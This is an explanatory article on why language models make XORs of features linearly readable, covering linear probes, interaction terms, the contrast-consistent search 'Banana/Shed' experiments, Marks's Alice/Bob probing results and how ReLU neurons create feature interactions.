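# How language models linearly represent XORs and other combinations of features

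## What does it mean to read a feature linearly, and why is XOR the hard case?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. At each of its layers, it represents every token (a word or a fragment of a word) as a list of numbers called an activation. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2, each activation has 5,120 entries. Researchers want to know what information about the text an activation contains, and in what form. The simplest proposal is that the form is linear, meaning that each property of the text has a fixed direction in the space of activations, and you can tell whether the property is present from a weighted sum of the entries. A good deal of evidence fits this proposal for single properties. Combinations are harder to explain this way, and the hardest combination of two properties is the exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly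 one of them is true. Language models often represent XORs in a linearly readable form, even when they have no evident use for them. This is puzzling because the simple linear account gives no way to read an XOR.

### Probes and the additive picture

A feature is a property of the input. The simplest features are either true or false, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". To look for a feature, a researcher runs the model on inputs for which the answer is known, saves the activations at one layer and token position, and fits a classifier to them. The simplest classifier in common use is the linear probe, which computes a weighted sum w·x of the entries of the activation x and returns "true" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Geometrically, the weights w define a direction, and w·x measures how far the activation lies along it. The threshold sets the position of a flat boundary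 perpendicular to that direction, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in higher dimensions.

Researchers deliberately use so weak a classifier because a weighted sum can compute very little on its own. A more flexible classifier could compute the feature itself from other information in the activation, so its success would reveal little about the model. A neuron in the next layer also begins by taking a weighted sum of the entries, so if a probe can read a feature, the model can use it in a single step. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) credit Alain and Bengio (2016) with an early demonstration that linear classifiers extract features such as the presence of cats or dogs more and more easily from the deeper layers of vision models.

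Why should a weighted sum ever work? The usual answer is the additive picture, which the literature calls the linear representation hypothesis. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

activation = z₁·v₁ + z₂·v₂ + … + z_M·v_M

where z₁ is the strength of the first feature in this particular input (zero if it is absent) and v₁ is a vector that stays the same for all inputs. The activation for a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon would be a vector for tennis, plus one for Djokovic, plus one for Nadal, plus one for England, and so on. Peng and colleagues adopt the formula as a postulate from which to derive predictions, and they grant that there is much reason for scepticism about it.

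The number of features M is assumed to be far larger than the number of dimensions d, since there are many more than 5,120 concepts. In d dimensions only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but vastly more can be nearly perpendicular, and a model can store features along these. This is called superposition, and it causes interference. If a probe for feature i has weights w_i, its total is the sum of z_j·(w_i·v_j) over all the features j that are present. The term for i is the signal. The other terms are errors, which arise because the probe's direction is not quite perpendicular to the other features' vectors. Suppose that each of these overlaps is at most 0.01, that the probe's response to its own feature is 1, and that all strengths are 1. With ten features present, the other nine can shift the reading by at most 0.09. With five hundred present, the others could shift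 it by almost 5, far more than the signal of 1. So the additive picture normally comes with an assumption that inputs are sparse, meaning that only a few of the many possible features are present at once.

The vector that a feature adds to the activation need not be the vector that reads it best. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a "cat" feature that adds (1, 0) and a "happy" feature that adds (1, 1), two vectors that are not perpendicular. A probe with the weights (1, 0) responds equally to both features. But the weights (1, −1) give 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the weights (0, 1) give 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". These probes separate the features because each is perpendicular to the other feature's vector. Garg and colleagues also prove that adding features up linearly is easier than reading them back linearly. If at most k features are present at a time, the number of dimensions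 that linear probes need grows roughly with the square of k, whereas the number that a non-linear decoder needs grows in proportion to k.

### Four corners of a square

If two features, a and b, vary while everything else about the input stays fixed, the additive picture places the activation at a starting point c when both are false, at c + v_a when only a is true, at c + v_b when only b is true, and at c + v_a + v_b when both are true. These four points are the corners of a parallelogram, which is a square if v_a and v_b are perpendicular and equally long.

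| a | b | a AND b | a OR b | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe that adds the two coordinates reads AND if its threshold is 1.5, because the line a + b = 1.5 separates (1,1) from the other corners. With a threshold of 0.5 it reads OR, because the line a + b = 0.5 separates (0,0) from the others. XOR requires separating (1,0) and (0,1) from (0,0) and (1,1), but these pairs lie on opposite diagonals, and no line can separate them. If a probe could, its totals at (1,0) and (0,1) would both be above the threshold, so they would add up to more than twice the threshold. Its totals at (0,0) and (1,1) would both be at or below the threshold, so they would add up to at most twice the threshold. But the diagonals of a parallelogram have the same midpoint, so the two sums must be equal, which is a contradiction.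 The argument holds in any number of dimensions. A parallelogram in a 5,120-dimensional space is still flat, so the extra dimensions don't help.

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied machines that add up weighted yes-or-no tests of an input and compare the sum with a threshold. A machine's order is the largest number of inputs that any one of its tests examines. Parity is the question of whether an odd number of inputs is on, and computing it on n bits requires order n, according to the university course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*. XOR is parity on two bits, a and b, so the machine needs at least one test that looks at both.

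XOR means "OR and not AND", but a linear probe for OR and another for AND are not enough to read XOR linearly. Both probes compute the same weighted sum, a + b, and differ only in their thresholds. Their yes-or-no answers exist only after the comparison with the threshold, outside the activation, and combining them takes a second step that a linear probe does not have.

A probe can still score moderately well on XOR when the model does not represent it. The OR probe is right at three corners and wrong only at (1,1), so it scores 75% if the four cases are equally common. No linear probe can do better under the additive picture, because it would have to get all four corners right. This holds even when activations scatter around the corners, as long as the scatter is the same at all four. On balanced data, an XOR probe therefore has to beat 75%, not just the 50% expected by chance, to show that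 the model represents XOR. On unbalanced data the threshold is higher. A linear probe can get any three corners right, so the best additive score is 100% minus the share of the rarest case. If only one input in twenty has both features, the OR probe reaches 95%.

### The interaction term

What would an activation need, beyond the two vectors v_a and v_b, for XOR to become readable? It helps to change the coding. Let a and b be +1 when true and −1 when false. Their product ab is then −1 exactly when they differ, so ab is simply XOR with the sign reversed. Now write the activation as

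x = c + a·v_a + b·v_b + ab·v_ab

The first three terms are the additive picture, except that with the new coding, c is the centre of the parallelogram and v_a and v_b are half as long as before. The last is the interaction term, the part of the activation that depends on the two features jointly. The formula has four vectors for four cases, so it fits any four activations exactly and is not a hypothesis about language models. The only open question is how large v_ab is.

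To measure it, write x₁₁ for the activation when both features are true, x₁₀ when only a is, x₀₁ when only b is, and x₀₀ when neither is. Substituting the four pairs of signs and adding up gives

x₁₁ − x₁₀ − x₀₁ + x₀₀ = 4·v_ab

The left side, called the second difference, can be written as (x₁₁ − x₀₁) − (x₁₀ − x₀₀). This is the change that a makes to the activation when b is true, minus the change it makes when b is false. If a adds the same vector regardless of b, the second difference is zero and the four points form a parallelogram.

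The output of a probe with weights w depends on each of the four vectors only through its dot product with w. If v_ab is zero, the interaction contributes nothing, so no choice of w can read XOR. If v_ab lies outside the span of v_a and v_b, some w is perpendicular to v_a and v_b but not to v_ab. Along that direction the activation takes only two values, one for ab = +1 and one for ab = −1, and a threshold halfway between them reads XOR without error. If v_a and v_b are also linearly independent, a probe can read every other Boolean function of a and b too. Each such function is a weighted sum of 1, a, b and ab. For instance, AND is (−1 + a + b + ab)/2, which is +1 when both are true and −1 otherwise. Because v_a, v_b and v_ab are independent, some w gives a, b and ab the weights the function needs. Geometrically, the four activations are the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate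 any subset of those corners from the rest.

An interaction term v_ab that lies in the plane of v_a and v_b can also make XOR readable if it is large enough. When v_a and v_b point in different directions and v_ab = p·v_a + q·v_b, the condition is |p| + |q| > 1. For example, suppose the four points are at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and, for "both true", (0.2, 0.2) instead of (1,1). The line x + y = 0.7 then separates the points where XOR is true from the other two. But the "both true" point is now inside the triangle formed by the other three, so no line can isolate it and AND is unreadable. In two dimensions, lines can read at most 14 of the 16 Boolean functions of two variables, wherever the four points are.

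Out of the plane, by contrast, the interaction term can be arbitrarily small if there is no noise. Suppose the four activations are at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0.1), (0, 1, 0.1) and (1, 1, 0). The third coordinate is 0.1 when XOR is true and 0 when it is false, so a probe that uses only this coordinate, with a threshold of 0.05, is always correct. But the true and false cases of XOR are only 0.1 apart along this coordinate, while those of a are 1 apart along the first. How much activations vary along a direction is usually called salience, so the XOR here is readable but has low salience. Real activations scatter around the four points because everything else in the text varies too. If that scatter is 0.2 along the third coordinate, the probe can no longer read XOR reliably, while a and b stay easy to read.

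With real text, experimenters also have to replace the four activations with averages over many inputs, and the second difference then includes anything that correlates with XOR in the data. If sentences with exactly one of the two properties are longer on average than the others, and the model has a direction for length, that direction will appear in the second difference even though the model has not combined the two properties. Experimenters therefore prefer to build their inputs from templates in which the four cases differ in a and b and as little else as possible.

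### Separable, or readable to within a small error

"Linearly represented" has two meanings in this literature, and they support different conclusions. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) distinguish them in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. In the weak sense, a feature is linearly separable if, along some direction, every input that has the feature lies further out than every input that lacks it. In the strong sense, which they call ε-linear representation, some weighted sum (plus a constant) is within a small error ε of 1 whenever the feature is true and within ε of 0 whenever it is false. The strong sense therefore requires two tight clusters with a gap between them, while the weak sense allows the groups to be spread out and almost touch. Garg and colleagues use "linear accessibility" in essentially the strong sense. Probe accuracy, which most experiments report,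 is evidence only about the weak sense.

The difference shows up when features are combined. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let a be true when x₁ is above 0.5 and b be true when x₂ is. Each feature is perfectly separable, and their directions are perpendicular. Their AND is true in the upper right quarter of the square, which no line can separate from the rest. The points (0.49, 1) and (1, 0.49) lie outside this quarter, but their midpoint, (0.745, 0.745), lies inside it. Any line with the first two points on its "false" side also has their midpoint on that side. The best diagonal cut, x₁ + x₂ = 4/3, misclassifies one point in twelve.

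So a model that linearly represents a and b does not necessarily represent their AND if the features are merely separable, although this is often claimed. It does if the features are linearly represented in the strong sense with ε below 1/4, because adding the two weighted sums then gives a result above 1.5 when both features are true and below 1.5 when at least one is false. OR works the same way, with a threshold of 0.5. The square with four exact corners is the ideal case, ε = 0, and arguments that start from it rely on the unstated assumption that real features come close to it.

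Even then, AND can't be read as accurately as a and b themselves. With the values 1 and 0, a + b is 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the four cases, while AND is 0, 0, 0 and 1. The closest weighted sum of a and b is (a + b)/2 − 1/4, which is off by exactly 1/4 in every case. No weighted sum can do better, because its second difference is zero and AND's is 1, so the sizes of the errors in the four cases must add up to at least 1. XOR has a second difference of −2, so by the same reasoning its largest error is at least 1/2, which is the error from guessing 1/2 for every input. Under the additive picture, then, a and b can be read exactly, AND and OR can be read to within 1/4, which is close enough for a threshold to separate true from false, and XOR can be read no better than by guessing a constant.

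If a AND b has its own direction, the activation has a coordinate that is 1 when both features are true and 0 otherwise, and later layers can use it like any basic feature. No weighted sum of a and b produces this coordinate, so the model needs a non-linear step, such as a neuron that computes a + b − 1 and replaces negative results with zero. Once the coordinate exists, XOR can also be read linearly, because a XOR b equals a + b − 2·(a AND b), a weighted sum of three readable quantities. The same is true if a OR b has its own direction.

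In fact the interaction term is the same vector, up to a factor, whichever of these functions one names it after. With the values 1 and 0, the activation is

x = x₀₀ + a·(x₁₀ − x₀₀) + b·(x₀₁ − x₀₀) + ab·(x₁₁ − x₁₀ − x₀₁ + x₀₀)

and ab is now AND, while the vector that multiplies it is the second difference again. A researcher can describe one and the same set of four activations as containing an AND direction or an XOR direction, and nothing in the activations settles which. One could also admit "a XOR b" to the additive picture as one more feature with its own vector, which saves the formula at the cost of a longer list of features. A probe that reads an XOR accurately, on inputs where nothing else goes along with it, therefore shows that the model has somewhere combined a and b non-linearly. It does not show that XOR was the combination that the model computed.

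## What did the experiments on language models find?

The evidence that language models make XORs readable came from research on detecting when a model's output contradicts information the model has stored. A probe for truth would help, but training one usually requires statements that people have labelled true or false. Those labels record what people believe, and they are unavailable where a model has better information than its users. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues published contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. Later that year, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. In some runs, the resulting probes detected whether the text ended in the word "Banana" instead of whether it was true.

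### Searching for truth without labels

For each yes-or-no question, a researcher using CCS writes two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs the model on both and saves the activation at the last token, x⁺ for "Yes" and x⁻ for "No". The difference between "Yes" and "No" is large and useless, so the researcher normalises the activations to remove it, subtracting the average x⁺ from each x⁺ and the average x⁻ from each x⁻, then dividing every entry by its standard deviation.

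The probe takes a weighted sum of the normalised entries and squashes it into a number p between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss, added up over all questions, as small as possible:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term penalises that solution by being zero only if one of the two outputs is 0. To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. The researcher needs labels only at the end, to decide which of the probe's two answers means "true".

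Truth satisfies these conditions, and so does any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Farquhar and colleagues show this by taking an arbitrary property h and defining a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its averaged answer is h.

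They also prove a version for imperfect probes. Start with any probe and any property g, and on every question where the probe's answer disagrees with g, replace both outputs by one minus themselves. The two outputs now miss adding up to 1 by the same amount as before, in the other direction, and they are as close to 0 or 1 as they were. So the loss doesn't change, but the probe now answers g. (This requires a small correction to the second term, which in its original form favours outputs near 0 over outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues use the corrected version in their experiments too.)

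These proofs show that such probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe can compute those functions from a real model's activations. That depends on whether the activations linearly represent the XOR.

### Banana and shed

The main experiment used film reviews from IMDb. Farquhar and colleagues made each review into a pair of texts, adding a sentence that called its sentiment "positive" in one and "negative" in the other. They then added a full stop and one more word to both texts, using "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. They ran the texts through Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and took activations from layer 30 of 80.

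Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with two simpler methods that also use no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and k-means sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, here two. Both worked on the difference between the two normalised activations of a pair. Without the extra word, all three methods classified the reviews well, but with it, their accuracy on sentiment dropped to chance (50%). When they tested the same probes on telling "Banana" from "Shed", PCA and k-means did well. Of 50 CCS runs from different random starting weights, a substantial number reached 100%, while others learned neither feature.

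The strength of the effect varied by dataset and model. On DBpedia, a set of topic-classification questions, the correct answer was the largest source of variation in Chinchilla's activations and the extra word was the second largest. PCA and k-means therefore still found the correct answer, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. T5-11B, a smaller Google model, gave results much like Chinchilla's on reviews, but with lower accuracies. T5-FLAN-XXL, the same model after training to follow instructions, was less affected by the extra word, though some CCS runs still learned it.

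Farquhar and colleagues also tried a less artificial distractor. They told the model that Alice was an expert on reviews and inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. For T5-FLAN-XXL, this happened only when the opinion was repeated several times.

### Why the distracted probe has to read an XOR

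Consider what a probe must output to follow the word "Banana" with a low CCS loss.

| Closing sentence | Last word | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | Banana | 1 |
| "negative" | Banana | 0 |
| "positive" | Shed | 0 |
| "negative" | Shed | 1 |

The output is 1 when the text has both "positive" and "Banana", or neither. This is the negation of the XOR of the two features, and a linear probe can reverse its output by changing the signs of its weights. So the probe has to read an XOR, although the property it identifies in each review, "Banana" or "Shed", is a basic feature.

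A probe that read only "Banana" would not work, because it would give both texts of a pair the same output p, and the average of p and 1 − p is 0.5 for every review. A probe that read only "positive" would reach zero loss and output "yes" for every review, but the normalisation removes that feature.

The same conclusion follows from the formula for the interaction term. Let s be +1 for the text that says "positive" and −1 for the one that says "negative", and let h be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Leaving the review aside, the activation is

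x = c + s·v_s + h·v_h + sh·v_sh

Half the reviews have each word, so the h terms cancel when averaged over all reviews. The "positive" texts therefore average c + v_s, and the "negative" texts average c − v_s. Subtracting these averages turns x⁺ into h·v_h + h·v_sh and x⁻ into h·v_h − h·v_sh. The review itself adds the same vector to both, as long as it does not interact with the closing sentence, so the two activations of a pair differ only by the interaction term, 2h·v_sh.

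If v_sh were zero, the two normalised activations would be identical, and the probe would give them the same output whatever its weights. Its lowest possible loss would be 0.2 per question, from outputting 0.4 or 0.6, and its averaged answer would be exactly 0.5 for every review. A CCS run that recovers "Banana" with 100% accuracy is therefore good evidence that v_sh is not zero, since the words were assigned at random and so are not correlated with anything else about the reviews.

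The PCA and k-means results support the same conclusion, perhaps more directly. Both methods used only the differences x⁺ − x⁻, in which anything that depends on "Banana" alone cancels. They still sorted the reviews by that word, so the interaction term must have been among the largest that remained.

The intended use of CCS also depends on an XOR, because the closing sentence is correct when the review is positive and the sentence says so, or when neither is true. If t is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, the difference between the two activations contains both 2t·v_st and 2h·v_sh, and CCS finds whichever is larger. Unlike the combination of h and s, the combination of t and s has an obvious use for a model, since a text that describes a review correctly is likely to continue differently from one that does not.

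Alice's opinion falls in between. In that experiment, the XOR is true when Alice's word and the closing word differ. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their probe may be detecting whether the two words match rather than what Alice believes. It wouldn't be surprising if a language model kept track of whether a word repeats an earlier one, but nobody has suggested a comparable reason to combine "positive" with "Banana".

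### Shah's conjecture and the RAX claim

Sam Marks, who had worked with Max Tegmark on how language models represent truth, doubted in an online discussion of the paper that the banana result was possible. He argued that if normalisation had removed the word "positive", a linear probe could recover the distractor only if the model stored the XOR along a separate direction, and that the paper's plots did not show one. The points in the plots were coloured by the sentiment of the review, not by the word in the closing sentence.

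Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the model did this. He had seen the XOR in PCA plots that the paper left out, though he no longer remembered whether they were for "Banana" and "Shed" or for another distractor. He suggested that it might be useful for a model to store the XOR in an independent direction by default, because this makes every Boolean function of a and b readable to later layers.

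Shah did not claim that the suggestion always holds, because models are messy and three dimensions may sometimes be too many for two variables. He thought the combination might be especially useful in texts where a statement precedes a "Yes" or "No", since the truth of the answer is then itself an XOR. He speculated that the pattern would recur in other natural contexts.

Marks (2024) tried to prove Shah wrong and did not succeed. He reported the result on 3 January 2024 in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, where he named the idea "representation of arbitrary XORs" (RAX). The strongest form of RAX is that whenever a language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR, even when it has no reason to. His example is a model that represents "has positive sentiment" and "relates to soccer" at layer 5 and then, at layer 6, also represents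 whether exactly one of them is true. This goes further than Shah's claim, and Marks notes that Shah did not expect it to hold for arbitrary features.

Marks says a model "linearly represents" a feature if some linear probe classifies the feature accurately. He would normally also require the model to use the direction, but he deliberately drops that requirement here.

He had called the claim "absolutely bonkers" for two reasons. If XORs were as prominent as basic features, probes should fail on texts that differ from their training data in some way unrelated to the probed feature, but they often don't. A model would also have to represent exponentially many combinations.

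### The Alice and Bob experiments

Marks thought the CCS datasets were poor and chose two that he had made for earlier work, each with about 1,500 statements. "cities" contains true and false statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and "neg_cities" contains their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements in "cities" and the negations of those statements, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text then had three true-or-false features: has_alice (whether the speaker is Alice), has_not (whether the statement contains "not") and label (whether the statement is true).

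Marks ran the texts through LLaMA-2-13B and took the layer 14 activation at the last token, which was always a full stop. Since a full stop carries no information about the speaker or the word "not", the model must have moved that information there from earlier in the sentence. He trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the other 20%.

Three pairs can be formed from these features, and their XORs are not equally strange.

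| XOR | True when | Natural meaning |
|---|---|---|
| has_not XOR label | the city is in the named country, with or without "not" | the city and the country belong together |
| has_alice XOR has_not | Alice speaks without "not", or Bob speaks with it | none |
| has_alice XOR label | Alice says something false, or Bob something true | none |

For statements about which country a city is in, has_not XOR label has a natural meaning, because it is true exactly when the city is in the named country. "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" contains "not" and is true, so the XOR is false. "The city of Oslo is in Venezuela" has no "not" and is false, so the XOR is again false. A model could hardly judge such statements without first working out whether the city and country match, so one would expect a probe to find this. It would be at least as natural to treat the match as the basic feature and the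 truth of the whole statement as the XOR of the match and has_not. Marks therefore gave more weight to has_alice XOR has_not, for which he could think of no use.

Linear probes can also classify statements by that XOR. Marks found probes that did so with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case he examined. On about 600 test statements, the accuracy of a probe at the additive ceiling of 75% would vary by only about two percentage points from one sample to the next, so sampling variation would not explain a nearly perfect score.

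The training set had roughly 2,400 statements, while each activation had 5,120 entries. A linear probe with that many weights can generally fit any labelling of its training data, so the evidence has to come from the test set, which wasn't fully independent of the training set. Readers noticed that some probes, for features that a control version of the model did not represent, scored well below 50%, which should not happen with independent data. Marks traced this to how the statements were split between the two sets. For example, if the full set has as many true as false statements about India, and more of the true ones happen to land in the training set, then more of the false ones land in the test set. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth will then do worse than chance.

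A flaw of this kind is unlikely to have also raised the score for has_alice XOR has_not. A statement and its negation have the same speaker but differ in "not", so their XORs are opposite. A probe that had memorised a sentence about Turin from the training set would therefore tend to get its negation wrong in the test set. The score for has_not XOR label deserves a little less trust, because a statement and its negation have the same XOR there, so memorising could help.

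In a second run, Marks centred the two datasets separately, subtracting the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and likewise for the unnegated ones. CCS normalises activations the same way, with "positive" in place of has_not and "Banana" in place of has_alice. After this centring, no linear probe can classify has_not accurately, but probes still had good accuracy on has_alice XOR has_not and on has_not XOR label.

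This run is a stricter test than the first. Under the additive picture, centring leaves only the vector for the speaker, which gives no information about the XOR because Alice speaks as many negated as unnegated statements. The OR probe no longer works, so the highest accuracy possible under the additive picture falls from 75% to 50%. Good accuracy can then come only from an interaction term or from something that correlates with the XOR. Such a correlate is implausible here because Marks assigned the speakers himself.

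Marks also looked at where the features lie among the principal components, which PCA ranks by how much the activations vary along them. He found has_not on the first component and has_alice on the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. He plotted the XOR on the seventh to tenth components, where one reader pointed out that the points with a true and a false XOR were still somewhat mixed. The XOR is therefore less salient than the features it combines. This is compatible with the banana result, in which an XOR was one of the most prominent things PCA found, because subtracting one activation of each pair from the other had already cancelled the larger directions in that experiment.

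In one further variation, he ended the text with "Alice" or "Bob" and took the activation at that name. In a second, closer to the experiment at Google DeepMind, each input was a passage generated by LLaMA-13B, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". The features were has_true and has_banana, and a linear probe again read their XOR with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Because the passage was random text, "true" did not describe any claim, and it is hard to think of a use for the XOR.

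After criticism that the dataset was small, Marks repeated this last experiment with 10,000 inputs and added a third feature. He inserted a token before "true" or "false", either the one LLaMA-13B ranked most likely to come next or the one it ranked hundredth, and the third feature was which of the two he had inserted. He described this mainly as a check that the scores far below 50% would not come back with more data. He wrote that a more thorough test would need features that are clearly readable and do not depend on single tokens.

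Most of the features Marks tested depend on single tokens. The features has_alice, has_not, has_true and has_banana each record which word is at a particular position. The experiments also cover only one layer of LLaMA-2-13B, on short and mostly uniform texts, and they measure only what a probe can read. Marks did not intervene on an XOR direction to see whether the model's output changes. He showed that some pairs of unrelated features in this model have a readable XOR, which is enough to refute the additive picture for those pairs. RAX is a much stronger claim because it covers arbitrary features. When the model's weights were shuffled as a control, a probe for the same XOR did not beat 75%, which at least indicates that the effect depends on what the model learned in training.

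### Attempts to repeat the result

Readers of Marks's post reported two attempts to replicate his result, and XORs were less readable in both than in his experiments. One researcher used a company's internal model and 100,000 Amazon product reviews, putting "Alice" or "Bob" in front of each as Marks had done. Probes read the speaker and the sentiment of the review with more than 90% accuracy each, but their accuracy on the XOR of the two varied by layer and was at most about 75%.

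A score of 75% looks like the most a linear probe could reach if the model only added the two features, but the true ceiling is slightly lower when one feature is hard to read. Suppose a probe reads the speaker perfectly and the sentiment correctly 90% of the time. An OR probe is then right on 90% of Bob's reviews, where the XOR is just the sentiment, and on half of Alice's, where it always answers "true", for 70% overall. A score of 75% could therefore reflect a weak interaction term, or none at all if the sentiment was nearly perfectly readable. The researcher reported the figures as provisional and with low confidence.

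The other attempt used Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. The probes beat 75% only at the last layer at training step 16,000, and the report did not give the margin. When every layer is checked at many points in training, a few scores will exceed a ceiling by chance, so a single success of unknown size is weak evidence that small models represent the XOR.

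The Amazon result may differ from Marks's because of the data as much as the models. Amazon reviews are long and varied, and their sentiment is spread over many words, whereas "Alice" and "not" are single tokens in short sentences built on one pattern. One commenter suspected that the effect might depend on passages this short and uniform. Another predicted that models form XORs mostly between very salient features, such as those that depend on a single token, and much less between others. Both ideas fit the Amazon result, but neither commenter tested them.

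A public code repository, *geometry of truth*, adapts code from Marks and Tegmark's earlier work to track RAX during Pythia's training. It supports other open models and adds new datasets, but its description includes no findings. Nobody appears to have published a replication of Marks's experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The clearest positive results therefore still come from two old models, Chinchilla and LLaMA-2-13B.

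## How can neurons make a XOR readable without being built for it?

The probing experiments don't show where the interaction term comes from. One likely source is the non-linear step in every layer. Each layer of a language model has a block of artificial neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a non-linear function. The layer then multiplies each neuron's output by a fixed vector and adds it to the activation. The simplest non-linear function in common use is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron can easily produce an interaction term between two features.

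### One neuron with two inputs

Suppose a neuron receives two features, a and b, which are each 0 or 1, with weights w₁ and w₂ and no bias. Its output is

n = ReLU(w₁·a + w₂·b)

This is 0 when both features are false, ReLU(w₁) when only a is true, ReLU(w₂) when only b is true, and ReLU(w₁ + w₂) when both are. The second difference, which measures the interaction, is therefore

ReLU(w₁ + w₂) − ReLU(w₁) − ReLU(w₂)

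If both weights are positive, the ReLU changes nothing and the terms of the second difference cancel. If both are negative, every term is zero. If w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, ReLU(w₂) is zero, so the second difference is ReLU(w₁ + w₂) − w₁. This equals w₂ when w₁ is larger than |w₂| and −w₁ otherwise, which is −min(|w₁|, |w₂|) in both cases.

So a neuron combines two features whenever one raises its sum and the other lowers it, even if training never rewarded the combination. Training may have given the neuron a positive weight for a because that helps with one kind of text, and a negative weight for b because that helps with another. If the signs of the weights were random, about half of all neurons would have opposite signs for any given pair of features.

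For example, a neuron with weights 1 and −0.5 outputs 1 when only a is true, 0.5 when both are, and 0 otherwise. If a probe can also read a and b, then −3a + b + 4n equals the XOR, since it gives 0 when neither is true, 1 when only one is, and −3 + 1 + 2 = 0 when both are. With two neurons whose weights are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the probe doesn't need to read a and b, because the neurons' outputs add up to the XOR.

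The result for weights of the same sign depends on the neuron having no bias. A ReLU bends only at zero, and with same-sign weights and no bias, the neuron's sum never crosses zero. With weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1, the neuron computes a AND b, and the second difference is 1. Other active features shift the sum as a bias does, so same-sign pairs can also interact in a neuron with many inputs. Their second difference is positive or zero, while that of mixed-sign pairs is negative or zero.

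Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, made a similar calculation for two inputs that vary evenly between −1 and 1. They approximated the neuron's output with the best-fitting quadratic and used the coefficient of the product of the two inputs as the interaction strength. This strength equals the smaller of the two weights' absolute values times a factor between 0.6 and 0.75. The signs of the weights don't affect it here, because the inputs vary on both sides of zero, so their weighted sum crosses the bend either way.

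Tsang and colleagues also prove that two inputs can interact in a network's output only if some neuron depends on both. The reverse is nearly always true, though they give an exception in which two neurons with exactly opposite weights cancel each other's interactions, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Training is very unlikely to produce this exact match. Even if it did, a probe that gave the two neurons different weights could still pick up the interaction.

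ReLU is a simplification here. Each neuron in LLaMA 2 computes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one through a smooth non-linear function, and multiplies it by the other. If a contributes to one sum and b to the other, the product contains a·b directly.

A single neuron in a real network is of little use to a probe, because it responds to many features besides a and b, and these change its output more than the interaction between a and b does. To read the XOR, a probe has to combine many neurons.

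### A network trained to compute every AND

Adam Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network that receives 100 true-or-false inputs, of which exactly three are true, and has to output the AND of every pair. There are 4,950 pairs but only 1,000 ReLU neurons, so the pairs have to share neurons. Each output is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs plus a constant, so the second layer is in effect a separate linear readout for every pair. The task is a version of the "universal AND" problem, which Hänni and colleagues had posed theoretically. Their version allows the inputs to be in superposition, but Newgas gave each input its own entry in the input vector, so that only neurons were scarce.

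With three inputs active, three of the 4,950 pairs have both members true, 291 have one true, and 4,656 have neither. A network that always output zero would be right for 99.94% of the pairs. Newgas therefore weighted the errors so that the three cases counted equally, arguing that the readout stands in for the rest of a larger network, which would use the ANDs. He also used weight decay, a standard training penalty on the squares of the weights.

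In the trained network, almost all of a neuron's input weights took one of two values, a positive u or a negative l, with no discernible pattern in which input got which. Newgas gives u = 0.1 and l = −0.25 as representative, with about three quarters of the weights equal to u. Only the signs and ratio of u and l matter, because the readout can rescale the neurons' outputs. The average weight is close to zero, so activating another input raises some neurons' sums and lowers others', with little net effect.

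The circuit is dense, meaning every neuron responds to every input and contributes to every output. In Hänni and colleagues' main construction for the problem, each neuron connects to only a small random subset of the inputs. Newgas's network stayed dense even when he gave it 4,950 neurons, enough for each AND to have its own.

### Four classes of neuron

For any two inputs, v₁ and v₂, the neurons fall into four classes. Class A has the weight u for both inputs, and class C has l for both. Class B1 has u for v₁ and l for v₂, and class B2 has the reverse. If p is the probability of u, class A makes up p² of the neurons, class C makes up (1−p)², and B1 and B2 make up p(1−p) each. At p = 0.75, about 562 of 1,000 neurons are in class A, 188 in each of B1 and B2, and 62 in C. The paper gives class C's share as p(1−p), which must be a mistake, since the four shares would then add up to 1.125 at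 p = 0.75. Its later error formula uses the correct share.

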